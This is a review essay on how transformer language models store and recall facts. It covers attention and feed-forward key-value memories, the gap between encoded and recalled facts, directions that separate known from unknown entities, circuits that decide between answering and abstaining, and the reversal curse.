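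The second lookup is also less selective than these steps suggest. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) ranked a model's possible next words for the Colosseum prompt. "Italy" came first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. Albania is a country with no connection to the Colosseum, while Rome is the city where it stands. For "Tom Brady plays the sport of", the model ranked "football" first, but "golf", "baseball" and "quarterback" were also in the top five. The paper suggests that heads attending to the subject "misfire", extracting attributes other than the one requested.

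*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models. In the Qwen-based models, the attention blocks of the earliest layers contributed more to recall than the feed-forward blocks did. So we can't assume that the feed-forward blocks always supply the content and attention only moves it.

### Facts in attention's own weights

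Attention's value and output matrices can store facts too. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2025) prove this in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* for a one-layer transformer that reads a subject and a relation hidden among irrelevant tokens. The queries and keys pick out the subject and the relation, and the value and output matrices then map each to the set of all answers that fit it.

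Suppose the model has learned the capitals and currencies of France and Japan, and the prompt contains "France" and "capital".

| Source of the scores | Paris | Tokyo | Euro | Yen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "France" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "capital" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

"Paris" has the highest score because it is the only answer that both tokens support. "Tokyo" and "Euro" each have half its score, much as "Albania" and "Rome" ranked below "Italy".

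The two stages are easy to separate inside this model, because the query and key matrices do the matching and the value and output matrices hold the facts, but the model's answers don't show which stage failed. If the head doesn't attend to "France", or attends to it but has no facts about it, the first row disappears. "Paris" and "Tokyo" are then tied, and the model names one of them.

This also suggests how missing content could lead to a specific false answer, which Dinh and colleagues left unexplained. The relation still supplies candidates of the right kind. Nichani and colleagues found a related effect in training. They proved that a simplified model with a single head and no softmax passes through a stage they call "hallucination", in which it ignores the subject and gives each answer its probability given the relation alone. The model learns that the answer to a "capital" question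 is a city before it learns which city belongs to which country. The proof doesn't establish that a large model falls back on the relation when it lacks a fact, but the behaviour resembles how large models answer questions about obscure people.

Their results also show that a matrix can store more pairs when recall doesn't have to be exact. Kohonen's memory, with a d × d matrix, can return exact content for at most d pairs. A language model only needs the right word to score higher than every other word in its vocabulary, so some crosstalk does no harm. With random vectors as keys and values, the same matrix can store a number of pairs proportional to d², apart from a logarithmic correction. For d = 1,000, the limit rises from a thousand pairs towards a million. The one-layer transformer can answer every question correctly if the number of either its attention parameters or its feed-forward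 parameters grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts.

If a model gives the answer with the most support, adding words to the prompt should be able to change its answer. In *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 completed "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but answered "Chicago" when they put "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago" in front. They then added sentences such as "Do not think of Guam" to CounterFact prompts. The more times they repeated the sentence, the more often the false answer became more likely than the true one. Words merely related to the false answer, such as "France" for "French", also worked, so the models weren't just copying.

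A one-layer transformer can explain how mentioning "Chicago" in a prompt stops a model from recalling where the Eiffel Tower is. Its value matrix is the memory, and its query and key matrices are zero. Every token therefore gets the same attention weight, so "Chicago" adds support for Chicago as the answer, whatever the sentence says about it. The fact about the Eiffel Tower is still in the weights and its name is still in the prompt, but another answer has more support. The experiments used GPT-2, Gemma and Llama 2, which are old and small by current standards, and the instruction-tuned version of Gemma already handled "not" correctly to some extent.

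### Empty shelves and lost keys

When a model gets a fact wrong, it may never have learned the fact, or it may have failed to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases using only the models' answers, so they could include models whose weights are not public.

The WikiProfile benchmark contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, for example that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model has encoded a fact, the researchers give it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears. In one task the model has to continue the text, and in another it has to answer a question about what comes next. They count the fact as encoded if the model passes either task.

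Knowing a fact is harder because the model has to answer four questions without the article. Two are phrasings of the direct question (where did Oasis first play?), and two are phrasings of the reverse question (which band first played at the Boardwalk?). The model answers each question eight times and passes if more than half of its gradable answers are right. Testing it with and without thinking (intermediate reasoning before the answer) produces five profiles.

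| Profile | Encoded | Known |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking |

One study graded about 4.5 million answers from 13 Google and OpenAI models. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but models like these couldn't directly recall 26% to 34%. With thinking, that share fell to 11% or 12%. Smaller models more often hadn't encoded the fact. Among the Gemma 3 models, encoding failures fell from 85% with one billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion. Recall failures rose over the same range, reaching 33% with thinking and 40% without, because the larger models had encoded more facts that they could then fail to recall.

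The size of the gap between encoded and known facts depends partly on the scoring rules. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but as knowing it only if it answers all four questions correctly. If it had a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would encode 99% of the facts but know only 66%. Questions about the same fact are not independent, so the real effect must be smaller. Still, the headline figures don't measure the share of stored facts that a single question fails to retrieve.

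Comparing kinds of facts is more informative because the same rules apply to each kind. The table shows how many encoded facts two models recalled. Rare facts come from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, and popular facts come from the most visited fifth.

| Model | Facts or questions | Recalled without thinking | Gain from thinking, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | Popular facts | 84.6% | 11.3 |
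| Gemini-3-Pro | Rare facts | 63.3% | 20.1 |
| GPT-5 | Direct questions | 82.9% | 12 |
| GPT-5 | Reverse questions | 74% | 19 |

Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a much smaller difference than in recall. The strongest models seem to have encoded most rare facts but to need a better cue to recall them, although researchers have often assumed that models lack these facts. The Wikipedia text provides such a cue, much as the category names did in Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment.

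Models trained to think recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly, but at most about 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model find a fact it already has. They acknowledge that a model might instead work out the answer from related facts, which it's also more likely to have if it encoded the fact itself. They consider this less likely because their questions need only one step.

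The "keys" in the title are a metaphor for access. The researchers didn't measure key vectors, attention weights or anything else inside the models. A fact could be inaccessible because the name doesn't activate the right feed-forward keys, because a later head doesn't attend to the name, or because another candidate scores higher. Thinking could help with any of these, since each word the model writes adds new queries, keys and values.

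When models in the study failed to recall a fact, they nearly always stated something false, whereas Dinh and colleagues predicted that failed retrieval looks like forgetting. Partial, unverifiable and missing answers together made up less than 5% of the responses. The prompts asked for short answers only, which probably discouraged "I don't know", but the false answers were still failed retrievals by the study's definition, and a reader would call them hallucinations.

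### When the shelf is the problem

*Self-Keyed In-Parameter Memorization for External Memory-Free Dialogue Recall in Frozen Language Models*, the paper on Skim, seems to point the other way. It traces three quarters of Skim's failures to storage and none to retrieving the wrong fact.

The two studies test very different memories. Skim writes at most 32 facts into one feed-forward layer. Its keys are the activations that enter the layer's output matrix, not attention keys, and it prepares them from questions the model generates about each fact. Matching is bound to be easier among 32 facts with their own practice questions than among everything a model learned in pretraining. The difficulty for Skim is selecting what to store before anyone has asked a question. It recalled 81.1% of names but only 36.9% of descriptive phrases such as "a lighter shade of gray".

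Skim's keys were imperfect even though the count of routing failures was zero. When the researchers told Skim which answer to store, it recalled about 98% of the facts with keys from the real question and about 91% with keys from its own questions. The stored answer was the same, so the keys must account for the difference of about seven points. Their scheme counts a routing failure only when the question retrieves a different fact, so it has no category for a question that matches nothing well. When Skim also had to choose the answer itself, recall fell to 63%, so storage was still the larger problem.

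### Names a model recognises

Ferrando and colleagues found a signal in language models that resembles a person's sense of whether they know something. They asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model gave at least two correct attributes, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that describe the residual stream as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set, to look for directions that distinguish known from unknown entities.

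Some directions were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four types. The "unknown" direction was active on "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The directions that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers, about where one would expect the model to have finished looking up the name.

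The directions also affected the model's behavior. When asked about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, the chat version of Gemma 2 refused to answer. Strengthening the "known" direction made it invent an answer instead. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the smaller model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could make it refuse to answer a question about a famous player. Removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals.

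These directions do involve a query-key match. Strengthening the "unknown" direction reduced attention to the name from heads that normally extract attributes from it. The direction appears at the name's last token, so it probably acts through the key there. The heads' attention then has to go to other tokens, perhaps to an attention sink. For an unknown name, the model would therefore avoid reading a value that contains little useful information.

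This is closer to Dinh and colleagues' conjecture than the exchange of values was. If a name looks familiar but the model has no facts about it, the heads still attend to it and the model makes something up. If the name looks unfamiliar, the match is weaker and the model declines to answer. But several parts of this explanation are uncertain. Strengthening the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly on average. The researchers added vectors about twice as long as the residual stream, which is a large disturbance, although they used random directions of the same strength as a control. The "unknown" direction might also cause refusal by another route, and the change in attention might be a side effect.

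The labels are also imprecise. If a model has encoded a player's birthplace but can't recall it, it would give a wrong answer, and the player could be labeled unknown. The direction might therefore signal failed recall rather than missing facts.

### Committing to an answer

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied questions that a model has no basis for answering. Some have no known answer, some come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and some need several documents, one of which is missing. In most of these cases, there is nothing to match and no content to read, the combination that Dinh and colleagues left out.

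Before a model writes its first token, the researchers compare its highest score for a token that begins an answer with its highest score for one that begins a phrase like "I don't know". The difference correctly predicted in 97.6% of cases whether the model would answer. In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the difference was usually smaller for unanswerable questions, so the scores contained some information about whether a question could be answered. But the scores still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

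To find the responsible parts, the researchers put an adjustable gate on the output of every attention head and feed-forward block. They trained the gates to favour answering answerable questions and abstaining on the rest. A median of 5.2% of the components had a clear effect. Those that promoted answering were mostly in earlier layers, while those that promoted abstaining came later and often failed to override them.

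Amplifying the abstaining components moderately cut unsupported answers by about a third but raised the share of answerable questions that models declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even amplifying them a thousandfold didn't eliminate unsupported answers, while amplifying the answering components by the same factor almost eliminated needless refusals. The two groups don't act like simple switches, though, because removing the answering components made models switch from abstaining to answering far more often (31.7%) than from answering to abstaining (3.4%).

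The experiment doesn't test query-key matching. A gate scales a head's output after the head has compared queries with keys and read the values, and about a quarter of the components are feed-forward blocks, which don't contain attention heads. A head could promote answering because it attends to the wrong place or because it reads misleading content, and scaling its output wouldn't distinguish between the two.

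The results suggest that some hallucinations arise after retrieval, when the model decides whether to answer. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the separate contributions of the components they had found. The classifier was right about whether to answer in 81.4% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the models' own preferences. Adding these contributions together in the residual stream apparently loses some of the information about whether the question is answerable. The study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the recall failures in WikiProfile.

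### The reversal curse

Gershman and colleagues claim that people can recall values but not keys. Language models have a weakness that looks similar. A model that learns "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" can often complete that sentence, but fails when asked who directed "A Journey Through Time". Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse. If the model stores the director's name as a key and the film as a value, it would have to recall the key to answer the reverse question.

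A matrix memory actually contains the association in both directions. Multiplying a query by Kohonen's matrix M returns values, but multiplying M by a value v from the other side returns keys:

Mvᵀ = (v₁·v)k₁ᵀ + (v₂·v)k₂ᵀ + …

A transformer never performs this second multiplication, because information passes through each matrix in only one direction. In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, the key would be available but not accessible. To answer the reverse question in an ordinary forward pass, the model needs a second entry, with the film as the key and the director as the value.

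Ordinary training on "A is B" doesn't directly create an entry that retrieves A from B. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that learning the sentence word by word trains a model to predict B from a context containing A, but never A from a context containing B.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested which training signal helps models answer reverse questions. Their models saw some facts in both directions, so that they could learn that a relation was reversible, and others only in the forward direction. After standard next-word training, the models gave almost no correct reverse answers about the forward-only facts. Hiding words anywhere in the sentence and training models to fill them in worked much better, both in BERT, which has no causal mask, and in Gemma 3, which saw a masked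 copy of the sentence before the full one. For the simple synthetic facts, the researchers trained small models from scratch. The last column shows results from training that hid other words but never the name that the reverse question asks for.

| Facts | Without a causal mask | With a masked copy first | Name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple synthetic facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
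| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The models could produce the name only if they had been trained to predict it. In key-value terms, the name had to be stored as a value.

The researchers then compared a model's feed-forward activations when it answered the forward and reverse questions about the same fact, and found them far apart. A simple classifier also couldn't reliably distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to some other fact. These results fit the fact being stored as two separate entries better than as one entry that works both ways. Some distance is unsurprising, however, because the activations come from the point where the model predicts its answer, and the two answers are different words. The classifier also couldn't have detected a nonlinear link between the two directions.

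Other work suggests that the second entry can form without any reverse examples. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. These sentences give no information about who is married to whom. A one-billion-parameter model then answered up to 50% of reverse questions correctly, compared with almost none before.

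They explain this with a one-layer transformer whose query-key matrix is fixed at zero, so it always attends equally to the name and the relation. Training changes only the value and output matrices. Among the solutions that fit the training data, gradient descent tends towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values), which favours matrices with a simple structure. A version with one couple and no relation shows the idea.

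| | Input "Alice" | Input "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Output "Alice" | 1, from "Alice is Alice" | x, the reverse fact |
| Output "Bob" | 1, from "Alice's husband is Bob" | 1, from "Bob is Bob" |

The nuclear norm is √5, or about 2.24, when x is 0, and it falls to 2 when x is 1 and all four entries are equal, so the simplest matrix includes the reverse fact. Without the two identity sentences, their entries are 0 and the norm is 1 + x for positive x. The simplest solution then leaves x at 0, and the reversal curse appears. Ma and colleagues prove the full result for many couples, assuming that the vector for "wife" is exactly the opposite of the vector for "husband".

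By Dinh and colleagues' definition, the reversal curse in this model is a match without content. The model attends to "Bob", but nothing there points to "Alice". It can't be a failed match, because the attention weights never change.

In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Boshi Wang and Huan Sun (2025) propose a different cause, that transformers represent the same concept inconsistently and mix it up with other concepts. A model they designed to predict representations instead of words overcame the curse without reversed training data, and separate memory layers improved it further. If they are right, the model's representation of the film in the question might not match the one it formed when it learned about the film, and the failure would be at least partly a failure of matching.

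Models without a causal mask can use either end of a fact as a key. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, studied diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words anywhere in a text. In these models, the first attention layer copies the wording of the relation to whichever name is visible, and the next few feed-forward blocks use the combination to look up the fact. In an ordinary language model, the causal mask prevents this copying when the relation comes after the name.

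Even so, changing a fact in one direction doesn't change it in the other. The researchers edited facts in two diffusion models by writing new key-value pairs into the early feed-forward blocks, with separate pairs for the forward and reverse questions. On one benchmark, this raised accuracy on reverse questions from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA-8B and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream-7B. Published editing methods for ordinary language models raised it by less than three points. The keys here are inputs to feed-forward blocks, as in Skim, but the result is again consistent with the two directions being stored as separate entries.

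The reversal curse is milder for real facts. GPT-5 recalled 74% of encoded facts when asked reverse questions, probably because its training data state many facts in both orders. Calderon and colleagues also found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when both were multiple-choice. They conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and only fail to recall it.

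Multiple choice doesn't establish this, because it lets a model use the forward direction. If "Oasis" is among the options, the model can look up where Oasis first played and check whether it was the Boardwalk, which requires only one entry, with the band as the key. Thinking may help for the same reason, since a model can write down a few bands and check each one. In GPT-5, thinking reduced the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.
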